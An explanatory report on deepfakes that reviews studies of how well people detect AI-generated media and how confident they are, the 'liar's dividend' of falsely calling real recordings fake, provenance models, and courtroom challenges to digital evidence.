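# Overconfidence in spotting AI media, doubt about real media, and the liar's dividend

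## Why convincing fakes could help people deny real evidence

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI to pass as real. The first ones appeared in 2017 on the forum site Reddit, where users put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, and the name now covers all convincing AI fakes. Most of the worry about deepfakes is that viewers will believe in events that never happened. This report deals with a different worry. If anyone can fake a video, people may trust real videos less than they should, and someone embarrassed by a real video may exploit that doubt by calling it fake.

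Commentators often conflate three claims. The first is that people overrate their ability to tell fake recordings from real ones (overconfidence). The second is that a person can escape blame by falsely calling real, damaging evidence fake, and the benefit of doing so is the liar's dividend. The third is that the public becomes more willing to call any recording fake, whether or not it is (general skepticism).

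These claims need different evidence. To show overconfidence, researchers must ask people to judge recordings of known origin and say how sure they are, as Köbis and colleagues did in their detection experiment. To show a liar's dividend, they need a genuine and damaging recording, one group that hears the accused person call it fake, and a comparable group that does not. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested such denials in an experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, and concluded that they may work for politicians. To measure general skepticism, researchers need people's verdicts on real recordings that nobody has disputed. They also need verdicts on fakes, to distinguish people who have started to reject everything from people who have learned to tell real recordings from fake ones.

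Overconfidence in spotting AI media, doubt about real media, and the liar's dividend can each occur without the others. For example, a viewer can be bad at spotting fakes and still believe every video she sees. A politician's supporters can believe his denial of one recording without doubting any other.

### Chesney and Citron's argument

Two legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019), named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, a long survey of the harms they expected from the technology. They distinguished two ways a guilty person could exploit it. He could make a fake that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery. Or he could simply claim that the real recording is fake.

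The second route begins with machine learning, which makes fakes that are hard to detect. The method requires knowledge rather than scarce materials, so it spreads well beyond experts. Once the public knows such fakes exist, viewers no longer treat a real recording as conclusive. A guilty person can then call the recording a deepfake, and an audience that already has doubts finds him believable, even if nobody has faked anything about him.

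Chesney and Citron thought existing trends would make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Distrust of the news was already high, and "fake news" had become a convenient reply to unwelcome facts. People also tend to accept information that pleases them, so a politician's admirers can use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to believe the politician's denials.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a recording loses force because the public knows about fakes. People have long known about doctored photographs. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, date the first reported trial over photographic manipulation to 1869, and photographs remained useful evidence afterwards. They think the speed and volume of fakery are what is new. There is also usually other evidence to check a recording against. Chesney and Citron open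 with a fake image of the gun-control activist Emma González tearing up the US Constitution. Journalists could debunk it quickly because the genuine picture, of her tearing up a shooting target, was already in wide circulation. That circulation would also have made it hard to pass off the genuine picture as a fake.

Chesney and Citron wrote that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". They offered no measurements, but the claim can be tested. Researchers could teach a random half of participants about deepfakes, show everyone the same genuine, damaging recording, and let a random half of each group also hear a denial. If Chesney and Citron are right, the denial should help the accused more among people who had the lesson. If it works equally well in both groups, that would be evidence of a dividend, but not of one that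 grows with education. The lesson might also lower belief in the recording by the same amount with or without a denial, which would be evidence of general skepticism.

A good lesson might have the opposite effect by teaching people to recognise real recordings, which would make false denials less convincing.

### Being unable to tell, and being too suspicious

Which outcome follows depends on what the lesson changes, and psychologists use two standard numbers to measure this. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells real from fake, and zero means they can't tell them apart. Response bias, written c, measures how far a person leans toward answering "real" (positive values here) or "fake" (negative values).

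Both come from the same two rates: the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the share of real items that she wrongly calls fake. A standard conversion, the z-score, turns each rate into a distance from 50%. Sensitivity is the first z-score minus the second. Response bias is the average of the two with its sign reversed. Suppose several people each watch 100 fake and 100 real clips:

| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
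|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious guesser | 80 | 80 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Skilled viewer | 84 | 16 | about 2 | 0 |
| Same skilled viewer, after a scare | 93 | 31 | about 2 | −0.49 |

Neither guesser can tell real clips from fake ones, and both get exactly half right, but the suspicious one rejects 80 real recordings, far more than the other. After her scare, the skilled viewer catches more fakes, which looks like progress, but she also rejects nearly twice as many real clips, and her ability to tell them apart has not changed.

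So a test that reports only how many fakes people caught cannot show whether they got better at telling fakes from real videos or just became more suspicious. In Jenkins and colleagues' study, people who received feedback on their performance became no more accurate, but they grew more inclined to judge later videos as deepfakes. This result is close to the last row of the table. Chesney and Citron's prediction requires public education to work mostly this way, lowering c without changing d′.

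Confidence is a separate matter again. Either guesser could be certain of every answer or of none, and the table would look the same.

### The dividend as a probability

How much doubt would be reasonable? Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the question as one of inference. A voter sees a political recording that has passed through an automatic detector. Four quantities matter:

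- π is the share of circulating recordings that are fake.
- s is the detector's hit rate, the share of fakes it flags.
- f is its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings it flags by mistake.
- v is the share of genuine recordings that carry a provenance record, meaning verifiable signed data that shows where a recording came from. (The book's own letter for this is c, which here already stands for response bias.)

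The model assumes that a forger cannot produce a valid provenance record. For a recording that has none and that the detector lets through, Bayes' rule gives

credibility = (1−π)(1−v)(1−f) / [(1−π)(1−v)(1−f) + π(1−s)]

and the dividend is one minus that, the probability that such a recording is fake. It is the room for doubt that a guilty person can hide in.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake and none are signed. A detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings would pass 855 genuine recordings and 30 fakes. Fakes would make up 30 of the 885 recordings that pass, so the dividend would be 3.4%. A useless detector that flags 5% of both fakes and genuine recordings would pass 855 genuine recordings and 95 fakes. The dividend would then be 10%, the same as the share of fakes among all 1,000 recordings.

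Working detectors therefore matter a good deal, but they are hard to find where the stakes are high. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a Canadian team's system in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-made. The team's co-director, Maura Grossman, had tried it in two real-life situations. Both times the algorithms disagreed too much to help, and a viewer who gets no verdict from the detector is back at 10%.

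Provenance records can lower the average dividend while raising it for unsigned recordings. Suppose that 90% of genuine recordings carry a signed record. Only 90 of the 900 are now unsigned, and the detector passes about 85 of those, along with the same 30 missed fakes. The dividend on an unsigned recording rises to 26%. Signed recordings have no dividend, so the average over all genuine recordings falls from 3.4% to 2.6%. But all the doubt is now about recordings from people who did not sign. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as the mechanism working properly, because it penalizes not signing. That is fair enough for a campaign office, which can choose to sign its videos, but harder on a bystander with an old phone, or on anyone who sends a clip through WhatsApp, which by default strips the data attached to a file.

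The formula also quantifies Chesney and Citron's worry. The dividend depends on the share of circulating recordings that a viewer believes are fake. If a public campaign raises her estimate from 10% to 30%, the dividend rises from 3.4% to about 12% with no signing and the 70% detector, even if the true share has not changed. Real viewers probably do not reason this way, and Darapaneni and colleagues concede that voters mostly do not update their beliefs like this. The calculation also treats the recording as drawn at random from the pool, whereas a real scandal usually comes with witnesses, a date and a place.

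The formula also leaves out the denial. The 3.4% is the doubt that a careful viewer should have before the accused person responds. His denial should change her mind only if innocent people deny more often than guilty ones. Suppose everyone whom a deepfake depicts denies it, but only half of the people caught on real recordings do. Then a denial doubles the odds that the recording is fake, and 3.4% becomes about 6.6%. If guilty and innocent people always deny, the denial provides no information and the figure stays at 3.4%. As more guilty people learn to deny real recordings, denials become less persuasive, at least to an audience that reasons well. If a denial still sways people when everyone denies, it must do so for some reason other than the information it provides, such as by reminding them that fakes exist or giving supporters an excuse.

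### Denial in court

In court, a denial can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, examines this problem at the tribunal in The Hague that tries war crimes and crimes against humanity. "Synthetic doubt" is Dashti's term for an objection that a digital item may be AI-made or AI-altered. A commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order can say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges eventually reject this, the objection may have delayed the trial and forced a costly dispute between experts, and it will have given the commander's supporters a claim to repeat outside the courtroom.

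Raising the objection takes a sentence, while answering it may take the original file, the device, platform records, specialist software and expert testimony. Atrocity footage is especially vulnerable to it, because the footage often reaches investigators after repeated reposting and compression have stripped out the traces an expert would want. Dashti would treat a missing provenance record on such footage as neutral. That fits the formula above, as long as v is the share of recordings of the same kind that are signed. For a social-media video from a war zone in 2017, that share is practically zero, so the lack of a signature is not evidence either way.

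So far this is mostly a forecast. No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind. In a Federal Judicial Center survey of US federal judges, only fifteen respondents had dealt with deepfake issues (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* gives the figure as fifteen of 931 and adds that ten of the fifteen had met a single challenge in 2024 and 2025. The survey counted challenges that judges noticed. It could not capture cases that the parties settled, or measure the time and money spent on objections, which is where Dashti expects the harm.

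Most of the denials that reached a judge have failed. Jenkins and colleagues list the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and a lawsuit against Tesla in which someone claimed that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Jurors may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jenkins and colleagues describe a mock trial that used a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. Jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because of expert testimony, and they worried more that the person who filmed it could not testify.

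Courts cannot automatically reject such objections, though, because some of them are right. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that in 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a case and sanctioned the plaintiffs over a deepfake video of witness testimony. Esquire Solutions describes a worse case in Texas, where an informant's fabricated recordings led to the indictment of an innocent person.

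The usual answer is to make the objector give a reason first. Under Dashti's proposal, the side that offers a recording explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector must then point to a specific problem, such as a missing original or inconsistent metadata, before the judges order a closer review. Dashti requires only a reason, not proof, because the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused. He would require less from the objector when the other side holds the original file.

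Furman's committee, which drafts the evidence rules for US federal courts, has a stricter version ready, draft Rule 901(c). It would require the objector to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. Only then would the side offering the item have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee thinks courts already have enough power to deal with lawyers who merely tell a jury that nobody can trust video any more. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a court overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

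In May 2026 the committee decided to keep the draft ready but not to amend the rule for now, because so few cases had come up. It then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, though few cases were known still, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

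## How far people overrate their ability to spot fakes

Without a working detector or a provenance record, a juror or voter has to rely on her own eyes and ears. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, a majority of Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos, according to The Nation (2026). Whether they are overconfident depends on how accurate they are.

### The 2021 experiment

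For *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) recruited 210 people online, most of them British, and showed each 16 clips of about ten seconds. The clips showed unknown people and had no political content, so participants could not rely on what they already knew or wanted to believe. Half the clips were deepfakes. Participants knew this and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start.

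A control group of 74 went straight to the task. Another 64 first read a warning by Chesney and Citron about the harms of deepfakes. The remaining 72 could win £3 if they judged one randomly chosen clip correctly.

On average, participants got 57.6% of the clips right, when guessing would give 50%. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.484. They leaned strongly toward answering "authentic" (response bias c = 0.518) and did so 67.4% of the time. As a result, they caught only 40.2% of the deepfakes. They wrongly called 24.9% of the authentic clips fake, according to Köbis and colleagues. An unbiased viewer with the same sensitivity would have scored only slightly higher overall, at 59.6%.

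Neither the warning nor the chance to win money helped. Every group got about 9 of 16 right, and c was 0.56 in the control group, 0.46 with the warning and 0.53 with the chance to win money. These differences are small enough to be chance. Most people in all three groups said they were highly motivated, so there was little room to increase their effort. The result is mild evidence against Chesney and Citron's prediction that education makes people doubt real recordings, but a modest shift could easily go undetected in groups this small.

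Köbis and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. After each clip, participants moved a slider between 50 ("as confident as flipping a coin") and 100 (certain). Their average confidence was about 78%, 20 points above their accuracy. After the last clip, they estimated how many of the 16 they had got right, and earned £0.50 if they were within one of the correct number. They weren't told about this question in advance, so they couldn't plan to answer at random and then guess eight to win the bonus.

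These paid estimates were also too high (p = .009), but by much less. The counts that Köbis and colleagues plot for individual participants give an average overestimate of about 0.66 clips in 16, or 4 percentage points. The same people, judging the same clips, overrated themselves by 20 points on the other question.

### Why the larger gap is doubtful

The slider makes people look more confident than they are. Someone who knows they are guessing should answer 50, which is the slider's minimum, so any error can only raise their answer. The midpoint is 75, so a participant who has no clear idea and leaves the slider near the middle appears to claim that they are right about three times in four.

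Köbis and colleagues also found that people with low scores overrated themselves most, with a correlation of −0.475 between score and overconfidence. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people don't know enough to see how bad they are. But overconfidence here means a person's estimated score minus their actual score, so a low score raises it automatically. Köbis and colleagues concede that this subtraction often explains part of the effect. It may explain almost all of it in their data, because it would produce a correlation of about −0.5 even if estimates had nothing to do with scores.

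Luck also affects scores. If everyone had the same 57.6% chance of judging each clip correctly, scores would still vary, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2 clips. The actual standard deviation was 1.9, so the lowest scorers may have been more unlucky than unskilled. But participants seem to have had almost no idea how well they had done.

Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, ran a similar test with different results. Their 454 unpaid volunteers came mostly from Reddit and Facebook. Each judged 20 ten-second clips from the public collection of deepfakes that Köbis and colleagues had used, and again knew that half were fake. A random half first read ten tips on visual flaws, such as skin that looks too smooth. The tips made no difference to accuracy or confidence.

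The volunteers classified 60.7% of the clips correctly, but their average confidence in each answer was 74% on the same 50-to-100 scale. But when Somoray and Miller asked them at the end how many of the 20 clips they had got right, the volunteers guessed about 10, two fewer than the actual number. They weren't biased toward answering "real", and there was no Dunning-Kruger pattern, since more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate.

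Somoray and Miller suggest that people go by feeling when judging a single clip, but when asked how many clips they judged correctly in total, they remember that random guessing would get half of them right. They also mention the simpler possibility that people avoid the ends of a slider.

Payment may also reduce overconfidence. Köbis and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment on AI-written text (Köbis and Mossink, 2021) in which participants exaggerated their ability when nothing depended on the answer, but not when they could earn money by assessing themselves accurately. That might explain why the paid estimates in the 2021 video study were closer to the truth. It can't explain Somoray and Miller's result, since their volunteers earned nothing and still underrated themselves. Asking for a total seems to be enough to remove most of the overconfidence.

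### Newer generators

Both video studies used face swaps from a dataset released in 2020, but current systems can generate a whole scene from a sentence. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 18 clips each and got 62.5% right, no worse than with the old face swaps. They had predicted 61.9% before starting, and their average certainty per clip was 63.7%, so on average they judged their own ability about right.

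This time the certainty scale ran from 0 to 100, which may have understated participants' confidence instead of overstating it. With only two possible answers, confidence should not fall below 50%, because anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch. Participants who used the lower half anyway, perhaps to mean "not very sure", pulled the average down.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 laypeople on the kind of photos people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They paired real photos with images from six recent generators and showed each person 20. Participants got 64.8% right, and their confidence averaged 5.18 on a scale from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). Tan and colleagues convert this scale to probabilities by treating 1 as 50% and 7 as 100%, which makes the average confidence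 about 85%.

The table compares these results, in percent:

| Study | Question about confidence | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Each clip, 50 to 100 | 58 | 78 | +20 |
| Köbis and colleagues | Total afterwards, paid | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| Somoray and Miller | Each clip, 50 to 100 | 61 | 74 | +13 |
| Somoray and Miller | Total afterwards, unpaid | 61 | 51 | −10 |
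| Xue and colleagues | Each clip, 0 to 100 | 62 | 64 | +1 |
| Xue and colleagues | Total beforehand, unpaid | 62 | 62 | −1 |
| Tan and colleagues | Each photo, 1 to 7, converted | 65 | 85 | +20 |

The gap between people's confidence in spotting fakes and their accuracy depends more on how they are asked to rate their confidence than on the technology. The gap is large whenever the lowest point on the confidence scale counts as 50%, and small or negative otherwise, so I would not read much into any single figure for average overconfidence.

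Averages also hide differences between people, some of whom overrate their ability while others underrate it. Xue and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by score. The lowest group got 45% right but had expected 59%, while the highest got 82% right but had expected only 64%. Luck exaggerates this contrast, since a group that scores below chance must have been partly unlucky, but the two groups' expectations differed by only five percentage points. In a 2026 study of manipulated videos cited by Xue and colleagues, Fatima, Wu and Uzun classed 22.4% of participants as overconfident and 27.6% as underconfident.

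People did overrate themselves compared with others. When Xue and colleagues asked participants where they would rank among 100 American adults, the participants placed themselves 12.8 places too high on average. That figure may slightly overstate their overconfidence, because the study ranked them against each other, and people who take online surveys may be better at spotting fakes than the average American.

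### Does feeling sure mean anything?

For someone deciding whether to trust her own judgment, the average gap matters less than whether she is right more often when she feels sure. With the old face swaps, this depended on whether she answered "authentic" or "fake". Köbis and colleagues found that people who correctly called a clip authentic were 79.8% confident, while those who mistook a deepfake for an authentic clip were 79.2% confident, so their confidence was practically useless as a sign that they were right. Confidence was somewhat more useful when they answered "fake", at 75.7% when they were right and 70.6% when they were wrong.

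Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 participants aged 21 to 40 clips of public figures talking. The participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

Confidence predicts accuracy better for still images. Among Tan and colleagues' participants, accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7. Tan and colleagues call this well calibrated, which overstates it, since people who were "completely certain" were still wrong about one time in five. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.379 between confidence and accuracy for portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Young adults identified these portraits about 85% of the time.

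Overconfidence seems worse with voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people judge both faces and cloned voices. Confidence tracked accuracy for the faces but not for the voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used voices in phone-scam scenarios. Participants classified only 37.5% of the recordings correctly, yet 47% of participants were "very confident" in at least five of their answers.

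Overconfidence may also affect what people share. Xue and colleagues found that overconfident participants were more willing to share videos they took to be human-made, and less willing to share those they took to be AI-generated. This is only a correlation, and participants rated their willingness to share right after judging each video, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do.

### The lean toward "real"

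The bias toward judging videos authentic that Köbis and colleagues found has not held up as a general rule. Somoray and Miller did not find it, and Xue and colleagues measured a response bias (c) of 0.02 with current video generators, where 0 means no bias. Tan and colleagues' participants also showed almost no bias, missing 34.6% of the synthetic photos and rejecting 35.8% of the real ones.

The tendency to judge media as real persists in some tests. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognized about 80% of real images, but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images in a more specialized set. Chen and Goh's participants also leaned slightly toward judging media as real. These studies differ in their images, participants and instructions, so they cannot show whether the public has become more suspicious since 2021.

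Tan and colleagues' participants could distinguish real photos from images made by the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, but only slightly (d′ of about 0.3). They identified 48.5% of the generated images as synthetic, a rate Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance, but they called only 35.8% of real photos synthetic.

### Calling real recordings fake

Overconfidence can lead people to reject real recordings, though it is usually cited as a reason they fall for deepfakes. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people wrongly called 51.3% of real receipts and lists synthetic, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

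When fakes are rarer, a larger share of accusations are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake and viewers perform as they did in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. They would catch about 40 of the fakes and wrongly call about 224 of the 900 real recordings fake, so 85% of their accusations would be false. Real viewers would probably make fewer accusations if they knew that fakes were rare. But with the same ability to tell real from fake, they would have to become very reluctant to call anything fake for most of their accusations to be correct.

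A police officer in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, judged a video of a girl vaping to be a deepfake with the "naked eye", without a forensic analysis. The video became the best-known item in a case that prosecutors announced in March 2021, when they accused a woman of using doctored images to harass girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad. News outlets around the world reported it as a deepfake case. Outside specialists saw no sign that the video was a deepfake, and prosecutors later dropped the claim that it was fake but continued to pursue harassment charges over anonymous messages.

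The officer was sure of a judgment that people often get wrong, and his position gave it official weight. By the time prosecutors backed down, the woman was already known internationally for a deepfake she had not made. Nothing suggests that the officer was lying, so this was not an example of the liar's dividend.

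## Whether calling a real scandal fake protects a politician

A politician in a damaging recording usually knows whether it is real, unlike the police officer in Bucks County. Two research teams have measured what politicians gain by calling a real recording fake. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether the lie works when the recording is a video, the case that most worried Chesney and Citron.

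### Two kinds of denial

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, modelled their denials on real statements. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. Schiff and colleagues call this strategy informational uncertainty. The politician says that there are so many fakes that nobody can know what is true, and he doesn't have to find fault with the evidence against him.

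Jim Fouts, an American mayor, responded more combatively when audio tapes of him making derogatory comments about women and Black people came out. He called them "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic, and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. This is oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames opponents for the story and calls on supporters to resist them.

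Schiff and colleagues expected informational uncertainty to work best on independents, who have no party loyalty to guide them, and oppositional rallying to work best on the politician's own party.

### Denying a written report

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers ran five survey experiments with 15,287 US adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a former politician (Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James or Todd Akin) had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a denial the researchers had written for him. One version, quoted in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they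 would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Denials raised support for politicians when the scandal was reported in writing. Across the four studies, denials that used informational uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), and those that used oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21 SD. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a person from the median to about the 58th percentile. In Study 1, 44% of people who saw no response from the politician said they would not support him or her, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

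Oppositional rallying raised support for the politician by 0.28 SD among voters in the politician's own party and by 0.17 SD even among voters in the other party. Informational uncertainty worked no better on independents than on the politician's own party, so the two strategies differ more in wording than in whom they persuade.

Similar gains in SD can mean very different things for votes, though. The *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives the full distribution of answers. This table shows the percentage of people who agreed that they would support the politician after reading about the scandal:

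| Participants | No response | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party, Study 4 | 23 | 40 | 36 |
| Other party, Study 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Same party, Study 5 | 31 | 40 | 49 |
| Other party, Study 5 | 23 | 17 | 23 |

Opponents mostly moved from "strongly disagree" to a milder answer, and hardly any became supporters. In practice, the denial helped the politician keep the support of his own side, which may be all he needs after a scandal.

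Denials may protect politicians by making people doubt the scandal, but the evidence is mixed. In Study 5, Schiff and colleagues asked participants whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after informational uncertainty and 35% after oppositional rallying. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant fall in belief, but participants were asked only whether they believed "the story about the politician". Some may have been unsure whether this meant the scandal or the politician's version. In Study 2, people who accepted the denial were as likely as others to say they believed the story. The Study 5 question is clearer, but it has been used in only one test.

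### Denying a video

Written reports have always been easy to fabricate, so these gains are poor evidence about deepfakes. In Studies 1 and 4, some participants watched a subtitled clip of roughly ten seconds showing the politician's remarks instead of reading a transcript.

Only one of the four tests with video showed a significant gain, with oppositional rallying raising support by 0.14 SD in Study 4. Schiff and colleagues conclude that denials are largely ineffective against video. This is probably right for the first study, where denials did significantly worse against video than against text. The second study is less clear. When the researchers left out the question about donating, informational uncertainty raised support after a video by 0.06 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. This result is compatible with no effect, or with one as large as the average for text.

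The politician also called the written story false and misleading but called the video a deepfake, which is a bolder claim because it implies that somebody deliberately made a fake. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in wording may explain part of the gap between text and video.

Oppositional rallying worked against video in Study 4 but not in Study 1, and the reason is uncertain. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% in the 21 months between the studies, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that the dividend grows with public awareness. But Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 US elections, when party feeling may have been stronger, and it drew on a different, much more attentive pool of participants. The supporting material also contains evidence against this prediction, because among the other party's voters, oppositional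 rallying worked better on people who were less familiar with deepfakes.

### Would a plain denial do as well?

Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, so if claiming misinformation helps a politician more than silence, the reason may be that denials help in general. Study 3 tested this in October 2021 with 2,996 participants, using only written reports. The politician claimed misinformation (with the informational uncertainty wording), denied the story without mentioning misinformation, or apologized.

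Claiming misinformation beat apologizing by 0.10 SD. It beat a plain denial by only 0.06 SD, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .167). So the study does not show that the spread of fakes has made lying about a scandal more useful to politicians than it already was. It does not rule this out either, since the reported p-value implies a plausible range for the difference of about −0.03 to 0.15 SD. Schiff and colleagues mention another possibility, that plain denials also work better than they used to because people already have fakes in mind.

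Neither team has made the same comparison with video, where it would be most informative. Politicians used to have no hope of denying a statement when a clear video showed them making it. If deepfakes have made a difference, a politician caught on video should now gain more by calling the video fake than by just denying what it shows.

### Drunkenness on video

Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that denying a video doesn't work. In early 2024 they recruited people in Germany through social media and a survey platform. After removing careless responses, they had 182 participants, mostly students. Each participant watched a real clip of a US politician slurring their words during a speech. Half saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and the rest saw Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers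 asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

Politicians who blamed a deepfake were rated 1.22 points higher for leadership ability on a seven-point scale. This difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over an apology in Study 3.

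The deepfake claim also made people more suspicious of the video, though it left many unsure. On a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated", the average after a deepfake claim was 5.21 for Phelan's video and 4.12 for Comey's. Even participants who read Phelan's apology, in which he acknowledged the video, were undecided on average (4.09), perhaps because slurred speech can sound like a slowed-down recording.

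Doubt about the video accounts for little of the leadership gap. The deepfake claim raised suspicion by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points, or a sixth of the gap. The other 1.01 points separate people who were equally suspicious of the video but had read different statements.

Much of that remainder may reflect harm from the apology. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work admits to being unreliable, and reliability was one of the qualities participants rated. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so its results can't show how much of the difference came from calling the video fake and how much from apologizing. Even the one-sixth figure is uncertain, because Grohmann and colleagues randomized the statements but not people's suspicion. Participants who thought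 well of the politician for other reasons may have been more willing to doubt the video.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The two sets of video experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Schiff and colleagues | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the denial with | Silence | An apology |
| Participants | 3,467 US adults | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Dates | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
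| Scandal | Offensive remarks | Apparent drunkenness |
| Familiarity | Half the videos were somewhat familiar | Politicians chosen to be unfamiliar |
| Outcome | Willingness to support the politician | Perceived leadership ability |

The comparison group matters most. A politician who claims a deepfake could fare no better than one who stays silent but much better than one who confesses, in which case both papers would be right.

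Grohmann and colleagues put more weight on familiarity. People tend to believe information they have seen before, so American participants who recognized a clip may have been harder to convince that it was fake, which could explain some of the difference. But denials worked against written reports of the same scandals, so familiarity with the scandal itself cannot fully explain why they failed against video.

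The later date may also have helped the German denials, since convincing AI images and video had become much more common. But the participants could not vote for either politician and had little reason to take sides. A politician's own supporters may be easier to persuade that a scandal is fake. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

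In a separate experiment with 788 people, Marquart and a co-author found that an accusation of misinformation or disinformation made an authentic video less credible, and the effect lasted three days. Participants found the milder charge of misinformation more credible than the charge of deliberate disinformation. Neither accusation changed their views on the policy discussed in the video. This is some evidence that a politician can cast doubt on a real recording, but that doubt may not help his support much.

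None of these experiments closely resembles a live scandal. Schiff and colleagues used politicians who had left office, to avoid influencing real votes, and some people would consider the politicians' remarks minor. Participants read the denial immediately after reading about the scandal, with no rival coverage in between. The researchers think a current leader with allies in the media might gain more, although voters' opinions of that leader may also be harder to change.

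### Trust in the media

Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation made no significant difference to trust in the media compared with silence. They had expected these claims to do wider damage by leading people to distrust the news in general. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among people who saw no response, so it may have had less room to fall.

In Study 3, trust was 0.12 SD lower after a misinformation claim than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 SD lower after a plain denial. This is most likely because apologies raise trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

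Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on trust either. Their sample was only large enough to detect differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so they would probably have missed a difference of 0.12. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but their distrust may have caused their suspicion. Both teams tested a single denial, so neither study shows what effect years of denials would have.

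### Fact-checking a denial

Fact-checking is the most direct remedy tested so far. In Study 2, some participants read the denial and then a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organization, confirming that the politician had made the remarks. The denial alone raised support by 0.077 SD. With the fact-check, support was 0.012 SD lower than when the politician stayed silent, according to the supporting material.

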